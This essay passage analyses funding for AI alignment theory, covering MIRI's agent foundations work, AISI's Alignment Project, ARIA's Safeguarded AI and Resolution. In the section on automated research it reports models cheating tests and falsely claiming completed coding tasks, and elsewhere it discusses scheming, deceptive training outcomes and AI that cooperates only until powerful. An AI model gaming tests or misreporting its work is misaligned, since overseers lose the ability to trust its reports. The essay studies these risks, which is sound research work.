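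MIRI (2020) put Open Philanthropy's support at $4.38M a year for 2020 and 2021, almost nine times the 2016 grant. But MIRI's share of Open Philanthropy's technical safety spending fell between 2017 and 2021. The 2017 grant was 9% of that year's $43.2M, or 28% excluding a $30M grant to OpenAI. The $4.38M for 2021 was about 5% of that year's $81.7M.

The estimate of 4.3% for the narrow theory share up to 2024 counted only two private gifts to MIRI. Adding the $14.6M in grants raises it to 7.6%. That is too high, because the donor of the larger gift restricted when MIRI could spend it. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), MIRI could spend $2.5M a year for four years and about $5.6M in 2025. MIRI no longer had an agent foundations team by 2025, and without the $5.6M the share is about 6%. Excluding MIRI's other research and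 its running costs would lower it further.

### Dewey's estimate and Soares's reply

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the core of agent foundations. Researchers in this area try to describe, completely and from first principles, how an AI system should reason and make decisions, without worrying about efficiency. They ask, for example, how an agent could trust a more powerful successor that it can't simulate.

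Dewey often found MIRI's reasons for the work hard to pin down, and settled on a reconstruction in four steps:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once these become capable enough.
2. Developers who have no satisfying account of how such a system should reason will probably make many mistakes in designing it.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
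4. Developers therefore need to understand what they are doing, starting with an account of how an AI system should reason and decide.

The research is supposed to protect against problems nobody has thought of, so the argument for it doesn't depend on any particular failure. The analogy is to basic science by Faraday, Maxwell and Turing, which turned out to matter in ways few people could have predicted.

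Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He mainly doubted whether MIRI's theory would apply to the first advanced systems, and he put the chance at about 25%. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design an AI system or fix a problem in one. AIXI, a well-known mathematical definition of an ideal agent, was similar to MIRI's work and did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Approximations that a computer could run might also lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

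He also thought that a very promising theory would have won more supporters among AI researchers. The best counterargument he knew was MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. This suggested that good work by MIRI could go unrecognised.

With both doubts in mind, Dewey gave a 20% chance that the research, once mature, would significantly help developers build aligned AI if people did relatively little other alignment work. He lowered this to 10% after accounting for other work. He thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and if that succeeded, he thought MIRI's theory would add little.

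He treated the 10% as the figure that mattered for funding. The 20% is more informative for a hedge, because the 10% is reduced to account for cases in which other methods succeed. Both figures assume that the research has already matured, so neither is the chance that a grant protects anyone. If the research had, hypothetically, a one-in-four chance of maturing in time, the 20% would fall to 5%.

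Dewey still wanted someone to fund the work because other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect it, MIRI could use the money immediately, and people whose judgement he respected were much more optimistic than he was. He wanted enough research to keep producing evidence about whether the theory would apply, and to give other AI researchers a chance to come across it and be persuaded. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

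Dewey thought that if developers needed MIRI's kind of understanding, failures in earlier systems would probably reveal this. His view is close to the argument for keeping a small team that can expand after a warning. But he was fairly sure that some failures would not appear in earlier systems, including those in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. In those cases, the warning would come too late for the team to expand.

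Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the reconstruction a decent summary but rewrote its third step. He expected some small early decisions to make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to an early-1970s choice about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He thought a careful team would most likely get stuck before it caused a disaster, either because it couldn't build advanced AI or because it saw that its system was misaligned and didn't know how to fix it.

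Soares thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that the field already used. He considered Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples of what basic theory can do. He explained that MIRI studied reasoning about unproved mathematical statements because any AI that reasons realistically about the physical world must rely on facts it has no time to work out. Without a theory of such reasoning, he thought, designers would have to guess at many important decisions.

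Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent. A reply from MIRI's side listed several foreseeable kinds of failure, such as a system that gains by misleading its programmers, but said there was usually no simple link between one open problem and one failure. That may be true of basic research, but it makes it very hard for a funder to check whether the work is relevant. If theory helps by making developers less confused overall, a grant can go well for years without producing anything an outsider could test.

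### What MIRI produced

Logical induction, the result that impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewer, is a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The method sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For distant digits of $\pi$, the price of "this digit is a 7" should settle near ten cents if no fast strategy can predict the digits.

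MIRI had presented logical induction to Dewey and Christiano during the review that preceded Open Philanthropy's first grant, so Open Philanthropy's money did not pay for the discovery. The discovery does help to explain why the funding grew.

Nate Soares (2018) wrote that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not meant to. He valued it for "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Logical induction provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier.

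During the grant years, MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant also published *Embedded Agency*, which contains the five-and-ten example. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) singled out two other public results. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as depending on how one describes the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among an agent's hypotheses. Some of MIRI's work belonged to the broad count of theory, including Evan Hubinger's new versions of debate and his use of complexity theory to compare alignment proposals.

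MIRI's largest effort after 2017 was a separate programme to find a basis for AI that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce errors. Researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares thought this work could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI (2019) reported doubling its research team in two years and adding eight researchers, against a goal of about ten.

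MIRI also decided in 2018 to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its leaders feared that a better theory of alignable AI could help others build more capable AI, and researchers reported thinking more freely without that worry. They also wanted to spend less time explaining half-finished ideas. Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, but accepted these drawbacks for the sake of faster progress.

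The faster progress did not come, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was flawed. They gave up partly because progress was too slow, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. Some staff still hoped to rescue the work. MIRI did not apply this verdict to agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale.

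### The closure of the agent foundations team

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers could make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and they had been surprised by how seriously politicians and the public were taking the danger. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll that autumn, and their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years.

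The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from this type of work in the time available. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or letting it continue as an independent group within MIRI's legal and financial structure with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

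One reader asked why MIRI, which wanted a worldwide halt to advanced AI, would drop research that could be finished during one. Someone from MIRI's side replied that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the replier considered its existence good on balance. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the closure but, after talking to the team, concluded that the researchers would be better off outside an organisation that had lost hope in their work.

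In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) described how the decision affected him. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs took up further time. A little over a month after losing his post, he had no grant and invited readers to make monthly donations. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same research, and he mostly intended to.

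Demski also disagreed with some of his former colleagues about secrecy. He thought it slowed research significantly by removing outside criticism, and he had found it hard to see how secret work would ever affect the world. There had always been an idea at MIRI that a good enough result would lead to something, but it was unclear, at least to him, what that would be.

### Money, method or time

MIRI's record can be judged by the three conditions for a research hedge: relevance, scale and delivery. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted the work's relevance in 2016, and that doubt has become more serious because companies still build their most capable systems with deep learning. MIRI answered that such systems would be too opaque to align, so developers would need a different basis for AI. But then even a successful result would have been hard to deliver, because Soares was not trying to match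 ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency. Developers would have had to give up a faster, more efficient method that already worked.

MIRI eventually had more money than it had asked for. In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4M a year and two years of reserves, he would spend no extra time on fundraising. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, and he planned to spend any additional money on prizes. MIRI (2024) reports yearly expenses of $5.4M to $7.7M for 2019–2023.

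Too little money is therefore a good explanation for slow growth in 2016 and 2017, when Open Philanthropy knowingly declined to pay for extra researchers, but a poor one for the following years. In 2018 Soares described funding as less of a bottleneck than before, though still something of one. MIRI (2020) called its funding situation good in the same announcement that reported the failure of its main programme, and it held no fundraiser from 2020 to 2024. A staff member later wrote that MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment and was making sure that any idea with even a little hope got funding.

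Critics of small budgets can reply that an organisation may be financially comfortable and still be far too small for its task. MIRI spent between $29M and $36M in total from 2019 to 2023, including administration, while Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution alone is $160M. If alignment theory has a funding threshold of $100M, MIRI never came near it. Such a threshold may exist, but giving MIRI more money would probably not have tested this, because its leaders had no research plan they were hopeful enough about to expand.

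The best explanation for what happened to the programme that began in 2017 is that its approach failed. The people who knew it best lost hope in it while they had money and nearly as many researchers as they had planned to hire. If Demski is right about the effects of secrecy, it may have contributed, and the fault would lie partly in how MIRI ran the research. Outsiders can't easily judge, because MIRI never published most of the work.

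MIRI gave lack of time as the reason its agent foundations team closed. This is hard to separate from lack of progress, since research is too slow only relative to a deadline. It also depends on a forecast, and if advanced AI takes several decades, or governments agree to the halt MIRI wants, the team closed too early. Still, in the years when money was not MIRI's main limit, slow progress and an approaching deadline explain its decisions much better than a shortage of funds.

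One case is weak evidence about whether theory in general can work. The funder in the earlier example, who gives even odds that the problem can be solved, should lower those odds only to about 45% after $36M of unsuccessful research. MIRI's growth did not test what a larger agent foundations programme would achieve, because much of the new effort went into the 2017 programme. MIRI was also an unusual organisation, with leaders who were far more pessimistic than most of the field.

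The case shows a weakness in funding a hedge through general support. Open Philanthropy's four grants left MIRI free to change direction, and the agent foundations team depended on two sponsors who stopped believing in it. They lost hope because they thought alignment was hard and time was short, which is when a funder would most want the hedge to remain in place. A funder who wanted to keep the option of expanding the team would have had to support the researchers directly. MIRI continued to attract large donations after it left the field. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10M gift from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. That is more than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in any single grant while MIRI still had an agent foundations team.

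## Larger programmes since 2025: the Alignment Project and Resolution

MIRI spent at most $36M in the five years to 2023. AISI's Alignment Project has awarded about as much in one round of grants, ARIA has £59M for Safeguarded AI, and Resolution has a grant worth up to $160M. These sums are hard to dismiss as token, so a critic now has to argue that much of the money goes to work that wouldn't help if alignment turns out to be hard, or that the results will come too late.

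### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15M, which was a lot for the field at the time. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy had given about $12M the year before to technical alignment and oversight, a narrower category than technical safety as a whole.

OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined the Alignment Project in February 2026. Earlier backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's AI safety institute and the funder Schmidt Sciences. The new money brought the total to £27M, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams applied, and AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grants range from £50,000 to £1M and average about £450,000. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen will use its grant to employ five researchers for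 two years (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

The fund's research agenda leans towards theory, and its fields include complexity theory, information theory, cryptography, economics and cognitive science. Many of the agenda's questions concern debate and similar methods of supervision. AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short forum post from the time of the launch, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

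AISI did not say in its announcement how many of the 60 projects are theoretical, but it described three to illustrate the range. One is clearly theoretical. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues will apply mechanism design, the economics of choosing rules under which self-interested participants behave well. They will also study what an AI system should remember, since its designers can make it forget.

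Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimiser whose results follow a known probability distribution. In principle, one could use that distribution to estimate how often training would produce a deceptive network instead of an honest one with the same score. They will test the optimiser at a meaningful scale, so the project mixes theory and experiment. The third example, from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, is a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The ELLIS project, which studies whether models can detect that they are being tested, is empirical.

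Four projects are too few to estimate theory's share of the money, especially as AISI picked three of them to show variety. If the share was between a quarter and a half, theorists received roughly £7M to £13.5M. Even the lower figure is more than MIRI spent in any year from 2019 to 2023.

OpenAI's reason for contributing $7.5M (£5.6M) is close to the definition of a hedge. It puts much of its own alignment effort into methods meant to keep pace with more capable models. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it argues for also supporting research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". But it did not reserve its contribution for such research. The money funded more of the projects that AISI's reviewers had already approved, about 12 at the average cost, and some of those may be useful mainly if current methods do scale.

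Funding sixty small teams from different disciplines is a sensible way to look for ideas, because their approaches are less likely to fail for the same reason. But none of the teams can afford to bring an idea into a frontier model, and it is unclear who would pay for the next stage. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August AISI had changed its plans, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although other academic grants should follow. It gives no reason, but several members of the team that ran the fund had left to start Resolution.

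### Safeguarded AI's change of direction

ARIA began Safeguarded AI in 2024 with an ambitious plan for formal guarantees. Researchers would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and a specification of what counts as safe there. A "gatekeeper" would then allow an AI system's action only if it came with a proof that it met the specification. The specification might cap the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

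Such a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. To show that a grid stays stable, an engineer can look for a quantity, similar to energy, that always falls when the grid is away from its resting state. If one exists, the grid must settle down. An AI system can search for this quantity, and a small, trusted program can check the answer. A sound checker will reject a false proof even if the AI is deceptive, but the guarantee still depends on people having written the right model of the grid and the right specification.

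ARIA has since given up two important parts of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18M award for a nonprofit that would have developed the machine learning side of the gatekeeper. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have turned down every applicant, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA put the money into mathematical tools instead. His successor, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that governments have become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

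The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is looking for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will then try to break the software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

A better firewall could limit the damage a misaligned AI does, so this work may still have some value in the hard world. But it doesn't make the AI aligned, and the developer of a dangerous system could choose not to put it behind a gatekeeper. Part of the budget still pays for new mathematics, including ways to describe systems that contain neural networks, so Safeguarded AI belongs in the broad count of theory. It is a weaker hedge against misalignment than the original plan was, though. Like MIRI, the programme moved away from its first aim because of the expectation that AI would advance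 quickly. ARIA expects to finish at the end of 2027.

### Resolution's case for a large organisation

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its head is Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist and one of the inventors of debate. The other founders are Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI and four people from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet, who had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment. By August, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Only part of this growth came from new hiring, since some staff moved from Timaeus and AISI. Resolution aims to have 40–80 full-time-equivalent staff in 2028.

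The founders want one large organisation partly because they expect different kinds of theory to fill each other's gaps. Debate theorists can prove that honesty is the winning strategy, but this is useless if training never leads the debaters to that strategy. Learning theory might show whether it would. Learning theory might also identify when in training an intervention would most affect a model, but not which behaviour to encourage, and debate could help with that. The founders' main evidence is their experience of working together across AISI and Timaeus, which is encouraging but only one case.

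Security is a more concrete argument for size. AI companies may refuse to share their best models with outsiders who can't protect them. If adequate security costs $3M a year regardless of an organisation's size, ten groups with $5M each would spend $30M of their combined $50M on it, leaving $20M for research. A single group with $50M would have $47M left. This puts small theory groups at a disadvantage if they need access to frontier models.

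The third argument concerns automated research. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from heavy use of AI systems, which requires expensive computing. If the early work succeeds, it hopes to raise at least ten times its original target of $100–150M. Coefficient Giving's grant provides $108M, plus $52M conditional on hiring and computing needs. The grant will pay for AI models to reason about theory and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs.

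A large organisation also concentrates risk. Research directors will choose their own topics, staff and working culture, which should preserve some variety, but all will report to Irving. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, though Resolution plans to raise money from more sources later. If Coefficient Giving lost confidence in Resolution, as MIRI's leaders did in their agent foundations team, several lines of research could lose funding at once.

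### Asymptotic guarantees and the middle course

One of Resolution's goals is to prove asymptotic guarantees, which are statements about what happens when there is enough training. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance of unsafe behaviour that people would tolerate. A training method has an asymptotic guarantee if there is some amount of training $N$ such that

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe behaviour after training of size } n)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } n\ge N$$

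For debate, the proof would have two parts. Complexity theorists would show that a debater who plays as well as possible is honest, apart from a small error rate. Learning theorists would show that enough training brings debaters close to that level of play. Proofs of the second kind exist for some simple learning algorithms, but not for neural networks.

Resolution doesn't aim to prove such guarantees for neural networks. Its researchers will assume that training has certain properties, prove theorems from those assumptions, then use experiments to bring real training as close to the assumptions as they can. They hope the theorems will justify more confidence even when the assumptions are not exactly true.

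A guarantee can also be correct but useless if $N$ is too large. Suppose the chance of dishonesty falls with the square root of the number of training debates, and a million debates bring it down to 1%. Reducing it to 0.01% would take 10 billion debates. Developers would need to know roughly how large $N$ is before they could rely on the result.

Resolution's programme falls between worst-case theory and ordinary empirical work. The debate theorems are worst-case theory, since they cover every strategy a dishonest debater could use within the stated limits. However, the assumption about training may describe only how networks usually learn. Christiano would reject the whole method if he could tell one plausible story in which a network violates that assumption and becomes deceptive. Other planned work, such as experiments on the "personas" that language models adopt, is mostly about typical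 behaviour. Resolution's founders expect to settle for much less than a proof that superintelligence is safe.

This compromise may suit a funder who thinks alignment is moderately hard. Clark believes developers can monitor and fix the failures of today's models, but wants better methods before AI systems start building large parts of their successors. Resolution could help if current methods fail at that point because nobody understands why they worked. It would help much less if networks violated its assumptions in ways that no experiment revealed.

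### Whether AI systems can do the research

Resolution's founders think automation has recently become realistic. Since late 2025, coding agents have been good enough to run experiments, and frontier models have begun to produce new mathematics, including a disproof of a well-known Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points. The founders also think theory is easier to automate safely than experiments alone, because researchers can check an idea both by trying to prove it and by testing it.

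They are much less sure about judgement. AI systems can prove clearly stated theorems, but they are worse than the best researchers at deciding which theorems are worth proving, and choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. This limits how much time automation can save. If such decisions take 20% of a theorist's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 3.6. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the factor would be only five.

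Some of the most detailed objections come from Resolution's own founders. Irving and Pfau co-wrote a paper that appeared a month before the launch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers decide whether the next one is safe. It argues that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

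The first difficulty is measurement, because nobody can safely release a powerful system just to see whether it causes a disaster. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and people often misjudge how much these reveal. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that people miss.

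Agents can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Current models already misreport their work on difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. People can usually catch errors like these today, but they may not be able to as the research gets harder.

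A collection of sound papers can mislead if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose a reviewer gives even odds that a new model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), then reads ten papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption and provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5%. AI agents make this problem worse because copies of one model share training and so probably share blind spots.

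Debate doesn't yet solve this, because existing versions break a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues therefore treat supervising such work as an open problem. So Resolution plans to improve methods like debate using automated research that those methods can't yet reliably supervise.

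The objections matter less for formal proofs, which a computer can check, but they apply fully to the choice of assumptions and to the claim that a theorem is relevant to a real network. Automation is therefore least likely to help with these two steps, which are where Resolution's approach leaves a gap between theory and practice.

Early evidence fits this division. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes how AI systems worked on ten known failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, with 28 experienced human researchers for comparison. According to the paper, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. If they don't, automation will speed up empirical alignment work before it does much for theory.

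### What remains unfunded

The new programmes have helped most with scale, one of the three conditions for a research hedge. In the invented example with a threshold, theory's chance of success in the hard world was 3.3% with $15M, and it would be 33% with Resolution's $108M. The real gain is probably smaller, because some of the money will go to experiments rather than worst-case theory. Still, funders have now tried to pay for both the mathematics and the engineering.

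The programmes vary more in relevance. Debate and learning theory address deception directly, while Safeguarded AI has moved towards protecting society from attacks. All three programmes are weakest on delivery. Many of the Alignment Project's grants may end around 2028, about when Resolution hopes to reach full size, and Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic both contributed to the Alignment Project, but this doesn't oblige them to train their models differently.

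More money and more groups may follow. Resolution's founders say that ARC and Simplex, a group that studies the structure of what neural networks learn, are also growing, though they give no figures. Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for her work in cryptography and advises the Alignment Project, has founded a theory institute called RESI with Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* sets out their plan to define AI safety precisely and then invent methods that provably achieve it under stated assumptions, as cryptographers did for encryption. The comparison is imperfect because cryptographers design their algorithms line by line, while developers get a neural network from training and understand little of what is inside it. RESI has yet to choose its research topics.

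Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that much of the next wave of philanthropy depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. This ties funding for worst-case alignment theory to the success of the industry it is meant to guard against. If AI advances quickly, donors will have more to give but theorists will have less time to use it. A collapse in the companies' value may leave theorists with plenty of time but little money.

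Agent foundations has gained the least. Resolution lists it under game theory as one of many areas of interest, but will start with only some of these areas, depending on which research directors join. Its founders are mainly interested in ideas from agent foundations that can be applied to language models. RESI may study incentives and strategic behaviour, which overlap with agent foundations but leave out most of its questions about how an agent reasons about itself. Neither organisation has announced a budget for agent foundations.

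Filling this gap would cost little by comparison, since the $3–4M a year that Soares wanted for MIRI in 2016 is less than 4% of Resolution's base grant. A funder who shares Dewey's doubts about relevance can defend leaving the gap. But the critics' complaint still applies to the narrow count, and a funder who thinks alignment may fail because nobody understands how an agent keeps or changes its goals can't treat Resolution's grant as insurance against that failure.

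## Whether theory takes scarce researchers from other safety work

A theory programme with a small budget can still slow other safety work if it employs researchers who are needed there. Optimists about alignment can argue that few people do safety research well, that theory attracts some of the best of them, and that these people would achieve more by working on current models. If all of this is true, a funder who looks only at the size of a theory grant will underestimate how much other safety work it displaces.

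Essays by two optimists make parts of this argument, but neither claims that theory takes people away from other work. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose writes that theory-first research before 2020 "did very little to improve our understanding of how to align powerful AI". She thinks it may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as that advanced AI will rigidly maximise a fixed goal. Her criticism of what theory produced would be just as serious if good researchers were plentiful.

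In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he thought alignment was solvable, that there were too few great researchers, and that many people in the field were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. But he was "really glad all this work is happening", and he proposed recruiting excellent machine learning researchers from outside the field rather than moving theorists into other work.

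One commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* had a sharper complaint. They thought that some of the brightest early thinkers on alignment had followed their own "nerd-sniping", which means getting absorbed in a puzzle because it is interesting. The commenter wanted MIRI's core team to try solving alignment with neural networks instead. This is nearly the whole talent argument, though a pessimist could make it as well as an optimist.

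### How scarce researchers are

In 2023 Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning systems more capable than their supervisors had about seven people. He believed that OpenAI wanted to hire more but that few great researchers were working on the problem.

Two years later, McAleese's census found 604 people in technical safety. The two counts may not cover quite the same people, but they suggest that the field can grow quickly. If 1% of machine learning researchers moved into alignment, they would outnumber everyone in the census.

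New recruits can't immediately lead a research group, though. Resolution's founders say the field lacks experienced researchers who could join the founding teams of new organisations, and that they may worsen the shortage by trying to recruit the same people. This admission is fairly credible because it gives donors a reason to hesitate.

Resolution also doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders worry that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. They have asked for ideas about how the field could create postdoc-like positions for these researchers. If an experienced researcher leaves a team that trains beginners to join one that doesn't, safety work loses some future researchers as well.

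AISI's Alignment Project, by contrast, received more good proposals than it had money to fund. AISI needed OpenAI's contribution to fund some of the projects its reviewers had already approved.

Both accounts can be right, because many academics can carry out a project at their university while few people can start and run an organisation. A funder who pays for university projects therefore competes much less for scarce people than one who wants to found a large institute.

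### What theorists would otherwise do

Theory takes researchers from other safety work only if they would otherwise have done that work. Theory brought Murfet into AI safety from pure mathematics, where he would most likely have kept his tenured post if he hadn't joined Timaeus.

Geoffrey Irving could have done empirical work. He played an important early role at OpenAI and DeepMind in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and he led the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment team before he founded ARC, and Kalai came to RESI from OpenAI's safety team. Kalai's co-founders, both cryptographers, would have been less likely to end up testing language models.

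These examples support the claim that theory attracts some very strong researchers, including people with rare experience inside AI companies. But the examples are all leaders, so they provide little evidence about the staff who work under them.

How much theory takes away from other safety work also depends on when the researcher entered the field. Belrose points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and sometimes ran toy experiments. Many of the best early researchers may therefore have become theorists because there was little else to do. Theory also took little away from other safety work in those years, since the alternative was more toy experiments. A theorist who starts in 2026 gives up much more, because today's models are capable enough to be worth studying.

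Theory's reputation may also affect beginners. The commenter who complained about nerd-sniping had repeatedly told anxious newcomers that they didn't need to master decision theory or model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, to work on alignment. If a newcomer spends a year learning these subjects and then moves to experiments, the lost year of empirical work wouldn't appear in any headcount.

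Theorists' choices after losing funding are better evidence than their CVs of whether they would otherwise do empirical work. When MIRI's agent foundations team closed, Demski looked for money to continue his research instead of becoming an empirical researcher. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a funder who cuts a theory grant may lose the theorist's work without gaining any empirical work.

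The Alignment Project could provide a much better test, through what happened to the 41 shortlisted teams that AISI turned down. If most of them went back to economics or mathematics, the grants probably took few people from other safety work, but if most turned to experiments on current models, displacement is a serious problem. The successful teams include both economists and machine learning researchers, so the answer probably varies a lot between teams.

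Researchers can do some of this theory without changing jobs. Resolution's founders say that research on heuristic arguments has produced conjectures in complexity theory that specialists in other areas of the field might be able to settle. A professor who proves one between other projects diverts almost no effort from empirical safety work.

New theory organisations can also take people from existing theory programmes, as Resolution did from AISI. A large new group could easily weaken a fund that supports smaller ones.

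Other safety work also draws researchers away from theory. Resolution's founders said they chose not to join an AI company partly because researchers there find it hard to resist more urgent work on current systems. They think most safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them empirical, and they worry about the same pull inside Resolution. Optimists can see this as people choosing the more useful work, but a funder who wants a hedge should worry, because the pull toward urgent work is likely to be strongest just before the hedge is needed.

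### Theory against trial and error

Whether theorists would achieve more by working on current models depends partly on how well trial and error works for alignment. Belrose thinks it works very well. Hardly anyone gets a complex system right the first time, so engineers find a fault, correct it and try again. Developers can also read and change every part of a neural network, which parents can't do with a child's brain. She expects training to remove a secret plan to harm people, because training tends to favour the simplest solution that scores well and such a plan doesn't improve the score.

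That last step is a claim about inductive bias. If Belrose is right, a learning theorist might be able to prove that claim under reasonable assumptions, and a proof would be useful even to an optimist.

Her historical evidence is also weaker than she suggests. She writes that MIRI has admitted its efforts "utterly failed", but that admission covered only the programme that began in 2017. MIRI's leaders did later lose hope in agent foundations too.

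The June 2026 replies to *PSA* contain a much longer argument about whether sciences grow from theory or from trial and error. One commenter argued that nearly every science began with trial and error, and another gave examples. Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked, and engineers built steam engines about 100 years before the science of thermodynamics existed.

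General relativity was the main counterexample. Einstein started in 1907 from the principle that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and reached his equations in 1915. He explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit only after that, and physicists did not detect the gravitational waves he predicted until 2015. The defender of trial and error accepted this well-known exception, but argued that relativity as a whole began with experiments that older theories couldn't explain. Astronomers had also measured Mercury's orbit long before 1915, so Einstein could check his theory as soon as he had it, whereas alignment theorists have no such measurements of a superintelligent system.

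The commenters in *PSA* came closest to agreement on early nuclear reactors, then called piles. The defender of trial and error first said that nobody had a developed theory of reactors when Enrico Fermi's team built the Chicago Pile. Another commenter replied that the physicists already had control rods and knew that a chain reaction would grow exponentially once each fission caused, on average, more than one other. The defender then applied the claim to the experimental piles of 1939–1941 instead. By 1940 physicists knew that a fission releases one to three neutrons on average and that slow neutrons split only one of the two main kinds of uranium. They couldn't calculate when a pile would become self-sustaining, partly because that depended on tiny impurities in the materials.

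So physicists used theory to identify the dangerous point and decide what to measure, and experiments to get the numbers. This is a good model for combining theory and experiment in alignment research if theorists can find a quantity that reliably shows how close a model is to becoming dangerously deceptive, but nobody has found one yet. The analogy also depends on the answer to the defender's question of whether alignment researchers know as much now as nuclear physicists did in 1940.

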